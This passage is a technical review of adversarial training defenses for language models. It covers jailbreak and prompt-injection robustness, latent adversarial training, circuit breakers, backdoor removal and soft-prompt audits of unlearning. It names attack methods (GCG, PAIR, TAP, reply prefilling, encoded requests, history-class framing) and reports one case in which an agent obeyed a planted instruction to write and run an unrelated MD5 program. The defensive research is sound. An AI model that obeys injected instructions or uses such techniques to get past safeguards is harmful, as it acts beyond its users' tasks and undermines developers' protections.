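If each ball protects mainly the neighbourhood of one request, it matters which requests are in the training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that limited coverage of requests is the main weakness of current methods. Adversarially trained models can still comply when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. Such prompts are fluent and ordinary, but far from the training examples. Their method uses a diffusion language model to generate varied, likely prompts for given responses, then runs continuous adversarial training on those prompts. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

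*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) also combines text attacks, including paraphrased requests, with perturbed embeddings during training, and takes about as long as CAT. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, average attack success on Zephyr was 1.25% with MixAT, compared with 5.0% for the published CAT model and 7.5% for their own. On Llama 3 it was 3.1%, compared with 6.3% for CAT. The tests used only 40 requests and four kinds of attack, so the smaller gap on Zephyr is about six attempts in 160, and the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

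Zhang and colleagues keep the attacks as they are and change how much each one counts. CAT and CAPO average the loss over all examples, so a few serious failures can disappear among many easy successes. Their method, WARDEN, minimizes

τ log E [ exp(L/τ) ]

plus a term that helps set τ. A small τ gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the average is 2. With τ = 1, the new objective is 2.43, and 88% of the training signal comes from the harder example.

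WARDEN helped most where the underlying method still let many attacks succeed. Adding it to CAPO lowered average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr. One version cut attack success on Llama 3 to zero, but the model answered only 65% of harmless questions. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because Zhang and colleagues tuned WARDEN's extra settings for each model but left the underlying methods at their existing settings.

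### A failure against prompt injection

Chen and colleagues compared continuous training with training on text as defenses against prompt injection. Their models receive a trusted instruction from the user and a separately marked message of untrusted data, which may contain a planted instruction. In training, the good answer w follows the user's instruction, and the bad answer l follows the planted one.

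Chen and colleagues started from Meta-SecAlign, an existing defense that trains a model on planted instructions inserted with fixed templates. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard loss that trains a model to prefer the good answer to the bad one more strongly than the original model did. They added ten free vectors to each planted instruction, placing them in random gaps within it, in a block between its sentences, or at its end. The vectors started as the embeddings of ten common words such as "the" and "of". For each example, they optimized the vectors for five or ten steps to make the bad answer more likely, then updated Llama 3.1 8B with DPO.

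The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of 9,160 test examples on which at least one of six fixed attack templates worked. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Training | Attack steps | ASR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text only | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors in random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Vectors in random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
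| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

None of the six settings improved on fixed text. The two best came close, and a gap of 0.4 points between single training runs means little. But both damaged the model. With the vectors between sentences, increasing the attack from five steps to ten also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 83.0% to 69.7%. All six models still resisted the templates far better than the untrained model, but that may be entirely due to the planted text, which every training example contained along with the vectors.

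### Training on searched text

Chen and colleagues then generated text attacks during training. For each example, eight parallel searches based on PAIR rewrote the planted instruction over 30 rounds. A judge model scored the 240 resulting responses, and they trained the model on the most successful attack. Because language models wrote the attacks and could process a whole batch at once, training Llama took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

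They tested the result with three attacks that the training had not used. A genetic search and TAP could make up to 800 attempts per example. The third, PISmith, trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning and then makes ten attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if all nine verdicts from three judge models agreed.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
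| Fixed text, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Searched text, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Searched text, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

Average performance on six ordinary benchmarks stayed between 47.1% and 47.5% in all three cases. The training also protected against other kinds of attack. Although the training attacks were readable sentences, GCG, with full access to the weights, succeeded in only 8.7% of cases after searched-text training with DPO and 5.8% with SecPO. Another white-box attack succeeded about equally often with either loss (9.7% with DPO and 10.6% with SecPO).

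SecPO changes one part of DPO's loss. With x for the clean input and x′ for the attacked one, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β log [ p_θ(w | x′) / p₀(w | x′) ] − β log [ p_θ(l | x′) / p₀(l | x′) ] )

where σ is the logistic function. The reference p₀ is the undefended model's response to the attack, and that model usually obeys it. SecPO replaces both reference terms with p₀(w | x) and p₀(l | x), the undefended model's probabilities when there is no attack.

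For example, suppose the undefended model's log-probability for the bad answer is 20 higher than for the good one under attack, but 30 lower without the attack. A trained model that finds the two answers equally likely under attack has improved by 20 over DPO's reference, which is the undefended model under attack. With β = 0.1, its loss is only 0.13, so DPO does little to improve it further. SecPO's reference is the undefended model without the attack. The same trained model falls 30 short of that reference, and its loss is 3.05.

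Developers can also reuse text attacks found on one model to train another, whereas embedding perturbations would generally be useless for a model whose embeddings have different coordinates. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on the attacks they had found against Llama, without searching for new ones. With the SecPO loss, the genetic search succeeded on 13.3% of examples, compared with 93.7% for Meta-SecAlign. In AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, success within 800 attempts fell from 78.8% to 8.8%. Instructions written on images never succeeded against the model in three tests where they succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 77% to 100% of the time.

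The attacks that still worked on Qwen often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, according to a project's instructions, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an unrelated program that used MD5, a weak hash function. The agent did so and also completed the user's task.

### Why the two sets of results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. The studies of CAT mostly compare it with a model without adversarial training. By that standard, the six settings in *SecPO* also look good, with ASR falling from 98.1% to 7.0% or less. They look bad only when compared with training on fixed text, and the CAT figures above don't include that comparison.

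Defending against jailbreaks and defending against prompt injection also require different behaviour. Refusal is the right response to every harmful request, so a general tendency to refuse can help a lot against jailbreaks. Under prompt injection, the model still has to complete the user's task, and the right answer is different each time. A crude change in behaviour that blocks jailbreaks would fail here and reduce the model's utility.

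The losses may matter just as much. CAPO compares the trained model under attack with the original model without an attack, the same choice that made SecPO more effective than DPO. CAT has no reference model but trains on harmless conversations. The six continuous runs used DPO and had neither feature. Changing the loss from DPO to SecPO reduced attack success by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 when the attacks were text found by search. It might also have helped when the attacks were vectors, but Chen and colleagues did not report that combination.

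CAT moves every embedding of the request, while the six runs left the planted text alone and moved only the ten added vectors. The runs had no explicit radius, but the optimizer, AdamW, roughly limited how far the vectors could move. It typically changes each number by about the learning rate at every step, here 0.0005, so ten steps move a vector of 4,096 numbers by about 0.32 at most. That is six times CAT's radius but less than a fifth of the typical distance between tokens in the earlier example. The vectors stayed close to the common words they started from, so this was a narrow test of what free vectors can do.

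The largest gap in the evidence is that Chen and colleagues tested the six continuous models only on fixed templates, which are a poor guide to robustness. Training on fixed text gave a score of 1.8% on the templates, but adaptive attacks then succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. Training on searched text with DPO gave a slightly worse template score, 2.3%, but cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to between 24% and 32%. On the templates alone, training on searched text would also have looked like a failure. The continuous models might therefore be more robust than their template scores suggest. Adaptive tests would not change the drop in their MMLU-Pro scores, however, because Chen and colleagues measured it without any attack.

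## Does training against perturbed hidden states protect against text attacks?

Training a model on small changes to its embeddings may protect it because those changes disturb its later layers in much the same way as text attacks do. If so, developers could perturb the hidden states directly during training. Models trained this way have resisted most standard text attacks much better than they did before, and in one set of tests the training also removed backdoors without using their triggers. The main drawback is that the models refuse more harmless requests.

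### Perturbing an inner layer

Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the model at a chosen layer. Let f compute the hidden states at that layer from a text x, let g compute the output from those hidden states, and let y be the desired answer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, look for weights θ that solve

min_θ Σ max_δ L( g(f(x) + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

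The attack δ is untargeted, meaning it makes the good answer less likely without aiming for any particular bad one. The model then learns to give the good answer despite the perturbation. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose early ones, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat. They also kept every perturbed number within the range of values that occurred in the batch without an attack.

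The argument for LAT is that many different prompts may produce the same harmful internal state. A role-play, a translation and a meaningless suffix might all work by giving a harmful request hidden states like those of a harmless one. Training the model to refuse in that state would then protect against all three, and against prompts nobody has found yet. But many hidden states correspond to no text, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and training on those could make the model less useful without stopping any real attack.

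Their results with text were mixed. They trained a classifier to detect descriptions of injuries and tested it on existing human-written adversarial passages. LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary and adversarial text only about 1% more than training on perturbed embeddings did. They also planted eight backdoors in Llama 2, each a nonsense reply triggered by a keyword, and then trained the model on good answers. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another. Both methods strengthened a backdoor under some settings. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

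### Aiming at a harmful answer

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the attack a target. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer r and a refusal c. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The attack adds a perturbation at four layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 2 7B), but only at the positions of the prompt.
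2. It adjusts all four perturbations together to minimize −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)), which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely.
3. It keeps the L2 norm of each layer's perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below a bound. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the bound by trying several values.
4. With the perturbations in place, training updates the weights to minimize −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)), plus a loss on harmless conversations without any perturbation.

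Unlike the safety term in CAT, the loss in step 4 has a minimum. Once P(r) is 0.001, the second term is only 0.001, so training does little to make the harmful answer even less likely.

For Llama 3 8B, the loss on harmless conversations penalized any change in the model's next-token probabilities. The table compares the original model with a version trained, without any attacks, to refuse harmful requests and a version trained against perturbations of both its embeddings and its hidden states.

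| Test attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

All five attacks use text, although the second also requires control over the model's reply. Accuracy on MMLU was 61.3% after training with perturbations, compared with 63.9% after refusal training alone. The model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests.

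Much of the protection came from refusal training, and the last column doesn't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding perturbations. Results on Llama 2 suggest that LAT may add little protection. Without LAT, refusal training with embedding perturbations reduced GCG's success from 16.8% to 1.9% and PAIR's from 17.7% to 3.0%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness but lowered a score for conversation quality from 0.622 to 0.586.

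On Llama 3, untargeted LAT was much less effective than targeted LAT against GCG and against attackers who write the start of the reply.

These were standard attacks, not adaptive ones designed to defeat LAT, so the low success rates in the table don't show how the model would fare against a determined attacker. Sheshadri and colleagues found the model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but presenting a request as a question from a history class still worked.

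### Backdoors and unlearning

A backdoor tests more cleanly whether training against perturbed hidden states protects against text attacks, because the trigger is known text that can be left out of the training. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. They trained each model with DPO to prefer harmless answers, with and without perturbing the hidden states at four layers. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

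With one trigger phrase in the prompt, the average score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. LAT did better on all five models. Without the triggers, scores changed little, and MMLU accuracy usually fell by less than a point. It fell by 2.3 points in one case where the training also included other researchers' guesses at the trigger.

This is good evidence that LAT can affect how a model responds to text it never saw in training. However, the trainers knew roughly what behaviour to remove, and they aimed the perturbations at harmful answers of that general kind. The test also used only the original trigger phrases, so other phrases might still bring out the behaviour.

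Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model. To make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues modified an existing unlearning method so that it also trained the model away from the original text. They then added perturbations to the model's hidden states that made that text more likely during training. They scored the model's familiarity with the books from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a summary of the story, the original model scored 0.575, the existing method 0.071, and the modified method 0.116 without perturbations and 0.039 with them. The version with perturbations also did better on questions in Spanish and with a jailbreak prompt. All these tests used fixed text prompts rather than adaptive searches. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.7% to 46.3% with the existing method, and to 45.6% with the modified method without perturbations and 43.9% with them.

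A model that scores near chance on material it was trained to forget may still retain some of that knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr 7B to forget hazardous biology, which lowered its score on a multiple-choice test from 62.5% to 37.4% without LAT and to 26.9% with it. Random guessing would score 25%. They then retrained the models on two examples of the forgotten material for up to 20 steps, and the scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Someone who can only send text to a model couldn't carry out this attack, because it changes the weights.

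### Circuit breakers

LAT has to search for a perturbation at every step. Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, need no such search. The method runs harmful text through the model and trains it to compute different hidden states from those of the original model. If h₀ is the original hidden state and h the new one, the two losses are

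max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text, and ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text

For example, if h₀ is (1, 0), a new state of (1, 1) has a harmful-text loss of 0.71, while (0, 1) has a loss of zero. The training applies these losses at layers 10 and 20. It starts with all the weight on the harmful-text loss and gradually shifts weight to the harmless-text loss until the two are equal.

A model that refuses a request never enters the state in which it would write the harmful answer. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers.

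On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of GCG from 44.5% to 2.5%, of PAIR from 18.7% to 7.5%, and of attacks that write the start of the model's reply from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's conversation score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Protection was weaker on Mistral 7B, where PAIR's success rate fell from 69.5% to 23.3%. The researchers chose the training settings using stored attack prompts, and the final test again used standard text attacks. An embedding attack succeeded in only 9.6% of cases on Llama 3, but *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached 100% after a few changes to the attack.

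Utility fell more than the conversation score suggests. Llama 3 refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%. The interrupted answers can also be useless. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) omits attack success rates for circuit breakers from its comparison because the model so often gave repetitive or meaningless replies to jailbreaks.

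LAT relies on the assumption that a perturbation found by gradient descent has effects similar to those of a text attack. Circuit breakers rely instead on the assumption that the model computes similar hidden states whenever it writes a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Circuit breaker training uses only states that real text produces, so it avoids the problem of unreachable states, but it may miss kinds of harm that its examples don't cover.

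Zou and colleagues tested a linear classifier that read Llama 3's hidden states and stopped harmful answers. It reduced average attack success from 32.6% to 9.0% against attackers who didn't know about it, so the hidden states behind many harmful answers have something in common. But when the researchers trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest for that category and similar ones.

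### Three later variants

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Lei Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces LAT's search with a direction measured from real prompts. To find this direction, it subtracts the average hidden state of harmless requests from that of harmful ones. Subtracting the result from a harmful request's hidden state makes it resemble a harmless request's, and the model learns to refuse anyway. This takes less computation than a search, and the perturbation follows a direction in which real prompts differ.

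In other researchers' tests, ReFAT's clearest advantage over targeted LAT was that it caused fewer unnecessary refusals. Yi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on harmless requests that look harmful. The model refused 10.0% of them before either kind of training, 29.2% after ReFAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT. They also tested robustness with the template-and-search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded 88.1% of the time against ReFAT and 12.9% against targeted LAT, but on AdvBench, with the same trained models, the rates were 65% and 67%. The gap on HarmBench therefore doesn't establish that either method is generally more robust.

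Yi and colleagues modified ReFAT in two ways. They subtract only those coordinates of the difference that vary least between pairs of prompts, because these should be the most reliable signs of harm. They also correct the hidden states when the model is in use, to reduce unnecessary refusals. A linear classifier estimates the probability that a prompt belongs to the group that merely looks harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold P₀, the correction moves the hidden state h by

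[log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w · h − b] / ‖w‖

along the direction of w, where w and b are the classifier's weights and bias. This is the shortest move that brings the estimate down to P₀.

Without the correction, Mistral 7B refused 83.1% of the harmless requests. The correction reduced this to 45.0%, still twice the original model's 22.5%. It also raised the success rate of the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues from 10.7% to 26.4%. A correction that makes prompts look more harmless can let some harmful ones through, as seems to have happened here. On Gemma 7B, refusals fell from 48.5% to 33.1%, and the attack never succeeded with or without the correction. The benefit on Llama 3 is less certain because the paper gives its refusal rate as 26.2% in one place and 36.2% in another.

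*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Training with perturbations that aim at a fixed answer or remove a single direction from the hidden states mostly teaches the model about one kind of failure, in which it simply complies. Real jailbreaks also produce role-plays, code and answers in other languages.

The method learns directions v₁ to v_K by adding each in turn at an early layer and measuring the average change c_k it causes at a later layer across many harmful requests. It chooses the directions that maximize the nuclear norm of the matrix [c₁, …, c_K], the sum of its singular values. With two changes of length 1, the nuclear norm is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles, so the search favours changes that are large and different from each other. It doesn't need any harmful answers as targets. The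 model then learns to refuse harmful requests with any of these directions added, while its answers to harmless requests stay close to the original model's.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B. The attack columns show the average harmfulness of the responses on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

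| Training | GCG | TAP | Requests encoded as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.7 | 9.1 | 18.7 | 29.9% |
| Target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

The limits of the older methods are clearest in the column for encoded requests. Targeted LAT and ReFAT hardly helped against these requests, although both worked well against GCG, so the hidden states they trained on apparently did not cover what these prompts do to the model. On Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B too, the target-free method did best against encoded requests, though it did not cause the fewest unnecessary refusals on Mistral. All these attacks used text, and none was designed against the target-free method.

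Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diversity of the perturbations. In a separate experiment, training on 64 dissimilar directions protected as well as training on the full set of 512, and both did better than a single targeted direction. But Chen and colleagues did not test 64 similar directions, so some of the gain over targeted LAT may come from the number of perturbations rather than their diversity.

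### Which hidden states can text reach?

Most language models process text from left to right, so the hidden states at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore can't change the hidden states of the request that precedes it, at any layer. It can change only those that come after the request, such as the ones at the markers that open the model's turn. When LAT perturbs the hidden states of the request, it makes changes that no suffix can make, though a prefix or a rewording might.

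Text has more influence over later positions at deeper layers. At the embedding layer, the vector at a marker's position is always the same. At deeper layers, it depends on all the preceding tokens, so 20 freely chosen tokens could give it up to 10⁹⁰ different values. A small ball around a hidden state might therefore contain states that other prompts produce, whereas the balls used in embedding training almost certainly contain no other text.

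Even so, nearly all of such a ball would be unreachable. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and all 10⁹⁰ values lie inside a ball of radius R. Balls of radius 0.9R around each value would together fill at most 10⁹⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the large ball's volume, or about 10⁻⁹⁷. Almost every point in the large ball is therefore more than 0.9R from any state these prompts can produce.

The perturbations used in training may not have to exactly match those that text attacks cause. If refusal depends mainly on a few directions, a text attack only has to move the hidden state far enough along them, and training can imitate that movement even if the perturbed states are unrealistic in other directions. Yi and colleagues found some support for this when they plotted the hidden states of harmful requests before and after five kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks moved the states towards those of harmless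 requests, and the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally the most successful, produced the most overlap.

Perturbing a deeper layer can also make the attack less like text. An attacker who inserts hidden states at a later layer can reproduce the effect of any change to the embeddings, and can also insert states that the earlier layers would never compute. Without a norm bound, the set of possible attacks therefore grows with depth, and an attacker at the last layer could choose the output almost directly. A bound limits this freedom but doesn't keep the perturbed states realistic. Limiting each number in the hidden state to its normal range, as Casper and colleagues do, isn't enough either. For example, if two numbers both range from 0 to 1 but are always equal when the model reads real text, the limits still allow (1, 0).

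In their Harry Potter experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to match the bound on perturbations more closely to the shape of real hidden states. They compared the books with generic rewritings and scaled the bound to how much the hidden states varied in each direction. When the prompt included a summary, LAT with this bound lowered familiarity only from 0.130 to 0.119, while LAT with the ordinary bound lowered it from 0.116 to 0.039. However, they also changed which weights the training could update, so the new bound may not be the cause of the smaller drop.

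Choosing a deeper layer therefore doesn't, by itself, bring perturbations closer to what text can cause. Two other approaches are more promising. ReFAT measures how real prompts change the hidden states and perturbs in those directions, while the target-free method perturbs an early layer and lets the model compute the later states from it. Testing how realistic either kind of perturbation is would require comparing the perturbed hidden states directly with those that successful text attacks produce, because the attack success rates above don't measure this.

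## What does a successful soft prompt reveal about a model?

An auditor can test whether a model holds private or dangerous information by asking for it, but a refusal or a wrong answer proves little, because another prompt might have worked. Soft prompts seem to offer a stronger test, because gradient descent finds them much more reliably than it finds text prompts. But if a few optimized vectors make the model state a fact, the auditor can conclude that the model already knew it only if the vectors did not supply it, and one vector can hold more than a thousand tokens of text.

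### Recovering what a model was trained to forget

*Soft Prompt Threats* proposes using embedding attacks to probe models after unlearning. The paper uses 55 short-answer questions to test a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and the unlearned version answered 3.6%.

The attack optimized vectors to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase that did not contain the answer. A single vector shared by all the questions raised the unlearned model's accuracy to 30.9%. Optimizing the vectors on a quarter of the questions gave 28.6% accuracy on the others.

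The optimization did not use the answers, so the vectors could not have supplied them. But some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any of 20 attempts, while the original model had only one. If a model has a 1% chance of producing the right character's name by luck, 20 independent attempts raise that chance to 18%. Drawing 100 responses per question without the vectors recovered 27.8% of the answers. Some of those answers may also reflect leftover knowledge, but the vectors clearly added less than the rise from 3.6% to 30.9% suggests.

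Using more vectors made the attack worse. With separate vectors for each question, accuracy fell from 25.5% with one vector to 20% with twenty. The researchers found that the attack overfitted to the agreeable opening, which was all the loss measured.

### The same answers from a model that never learned them

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They attacked Llama models fine-tuned on TOFU, versions then trained with one of seven unlearning methods to forget part of it, and, for comparison, ordinary Llama models that could not have known the answers. For each question, they optimized vectors to make the model produce the answer itself. If 3,000 steps were not enough, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16.

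The table shows the average number of vectors needed.

| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| After training on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| After unlearning (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the models were equally easy to attack. The pair with the lowest p-value, 0.509, differed by 0.45 vectors, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 1.8. However, the number of vectors varied so widely between questions, with a standard deviation of more than three, that even a true average difference of one vector would be almost useless for deciding whether a model knows a particular fact.

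Chen and colleagues then tried targets that no model could have known, strings of characters drawn at random from a set of 94. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400. Some searches failed and had to restart from a different random seed, but no string needed more than ten restarts.

These results don't contradict *Soft Prompt Threats* as directly as the title suggests, because Chen and colleagues put the answer into the attack's target, while *Soft Prompt Threats* kept it out. Chen and colleagues' optimizer could therefore write the answer into the vectors. This resembles testing a model's memory with the prompt "Repeat this:" followed by the answer, except that nobody can read the answer in the vectors.

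The model trained to unlearn Harry Potter probably retained much of that knowledge. When Chen and colleagues paraphrased questions by hand and asked them in a chat format, its answers contained all the supposedly forgotten information.

### What ten tokens cannot say

A short hard prompt could not have produced most of those random strings, however good the search. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. We can therefore compare the number of prompts with the number of strings, measuring both in bits:

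- 400 random characters: 400 × log₂ 94 ≈ 2,620 bits
- 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000: 10 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 150 bits

There are about 2¹⁵⁰ ten-token prompts and 2²⁶²⁰ strings, so these prompts can produce at most about one in every 2²⁴⁷⁰ strings. Random sampling hardly changes this. At most 100 different strings can each have a probability of 1% or more for a given prompt, so counting all of them multiplies the total by at most 100, which is less than 2⁷.

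Producing every possible 400-character string would take prompts of at least 176 tokens. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. For any transformer and any question, if prompts must be sufficiently shorter than the answer, there are some long answers that no prompt can produce.

The argument is much weaker for short answers. A person's name may carry only a few dozen bits, so ten real tokens could also convey it. Hard prompts are therefore not automatically safe for audits either.

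Vectors have no comparable limit. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, contain 655,360 bits. A model may not be able to use all of them, but Petrov, Torr and Bibi prove in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) that a suitably built transformer can produce any sequence of N tokens from a single vector. In their construction, each number in the vector encodes one output token, and the network decodes them in order.

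The 32,000 tokens of LLaMA 7B, an ordinary model, produced 24,426 different completions when each was used alone as a prompt. A non-exhaustive search that varied a single vector instead found 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

### How much text fits in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured the capacity of vectors in real models. They placed one vector in front of a text and optimized the vector until the model predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly. They also measured information gain, the text's total surprise in bits without the vector minus its total surprise with the vector.

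These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Text | Longest text stored | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| Fan fiction newer than the model | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The vector supplied a similar number of bits in each case, but fewer random words fit because they are harder to predict. Smaller models stored much less. Pythia-160M could fit only 80 tokens of a book into one vector. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama 3.2 1B stored 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors.

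The comparison between books and fan fiction supports Chen and colleagues' objection. The Pythia models were trained on the books but stored no more of them than of new fan fiction. This suggests that the test's result doesn't depend on whether a model was trained on the text. It doesn't show that memorized text would be as hard to store as new text, because a model may train on a book without memorizing it.

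The random 150-character strings in Chen and colleagues' experiment also carried far less information than the likely maximum. Each held about 980 bits, roughly a fifth of the information that a vector supplied to Llama 3.1 8B.

Kuratov and colleagues checked each prediction by giving the model the correct preceding tokens. When a model generates text by itself, one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 1,568-token experiment and found 99.96% accuracy with the correct preceding tokens but only 40% when the model generated the text by itself.

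A soft prompt of one vector could make Llama 3.1 8B generate an average of 1,438 tokens without error. Its training started with one target token and added another only when the model reproduced all the previous ones exactly.

A model doesn't need to be capable for a soft prompt to succeed. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first layer and retrained it briefly to repair the damage. A single soft prompt vector still made the one-layer model reproduce 97 tokens on average, which is longer than many of the answers an auditor might look for.

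### Supplying a text and bringing out a skill

A vector that makes a model recite a text doesn't necessarily give it usable knowledge of that text. Tarasov and colleagues added such vectors to multiple-choice prompts, each in front of the passage it encoded. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. On MMLU, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

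The damage came mainly from the early layers. When the first several layers were blocked from attending to the vector, accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but the model could no longer recite the text. The vector seems to force a particular output by disrupting the model's normal processing.

Skills are harder to supply than texts. A skill has to work on inputs that the prompt designer has not seen, and Petrov and colleagues show that prompts have limited influence on how a model processes such inputs. Suppose an attention head would normally produce the output t at some position. If a soft prompt of one vector takes a share a of the attention there, the output becomes

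t′ = a·v + (1 − a)·t

where v is what the head reads from the added vector. For example, the head may give "penguin" a weight of 0.6 and "swims" a weight of 0.2. If the added vector takes half the attention, these weights fall to 0.3 and 0.1, but "penguin" still gets three times as much weight as "swims". The vector pushes the output in one direction without changing the relative importance of the words.

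Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills a model learned in training but can't teach it tasks that need new attention patterns. The formula behind this limit is exact for one attention layer. In a deep network, the prompt changes a layer's output, which feeds into later layers and may change their attention, so the limit is less strict for the model as a whole.

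Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, also argue that for some tasks no prompt can produce optimal performance, and only changing the weights can. A soft prompt that makes a model perform well on many new examples of a difficult task is therefore better evidence of an existing ability than one that makes it recite an answer. Even then, training may have encoded part of the task in the prompt.

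### Counting vectors to measure how accessible a skill is

Instead of asking only whether a soft prompt works, Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, measures how many vectors a behaviour needs. For a model M, a set of examples D and a chosen loss threshold T, he defines the conditional distance as

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where L(M, D, n) is the loss with an optimized prompt of n vectors. A short distance suggests that the behaviour is easy to bring out, and a long one that the prompt has to specify a lot.

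Many tasks have no obvious threshold. Nordby therefore mainly looks for conditional saturation, the smallest n at which one more vector would lower the loss by no more than a small amount ε. (The paper's formula subtracts the two losses in the opposite order, so that any falling loss would satisfy it.)

He tested this on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. One task was to interrupt whatever text the model was reading and repeat a fixed string indefinitely. Another was ordinary next-token prediction, which the models had already trained on extensively. The table shows the losses for prompts of different lengths.

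| Vectors | Repeat one token, 70M | Repeat one token, 410M | Repeat nine tokens, 410M | Predict the next token, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 15.5 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 2.66 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.557 | 2.66 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.0023 | 2.66 |

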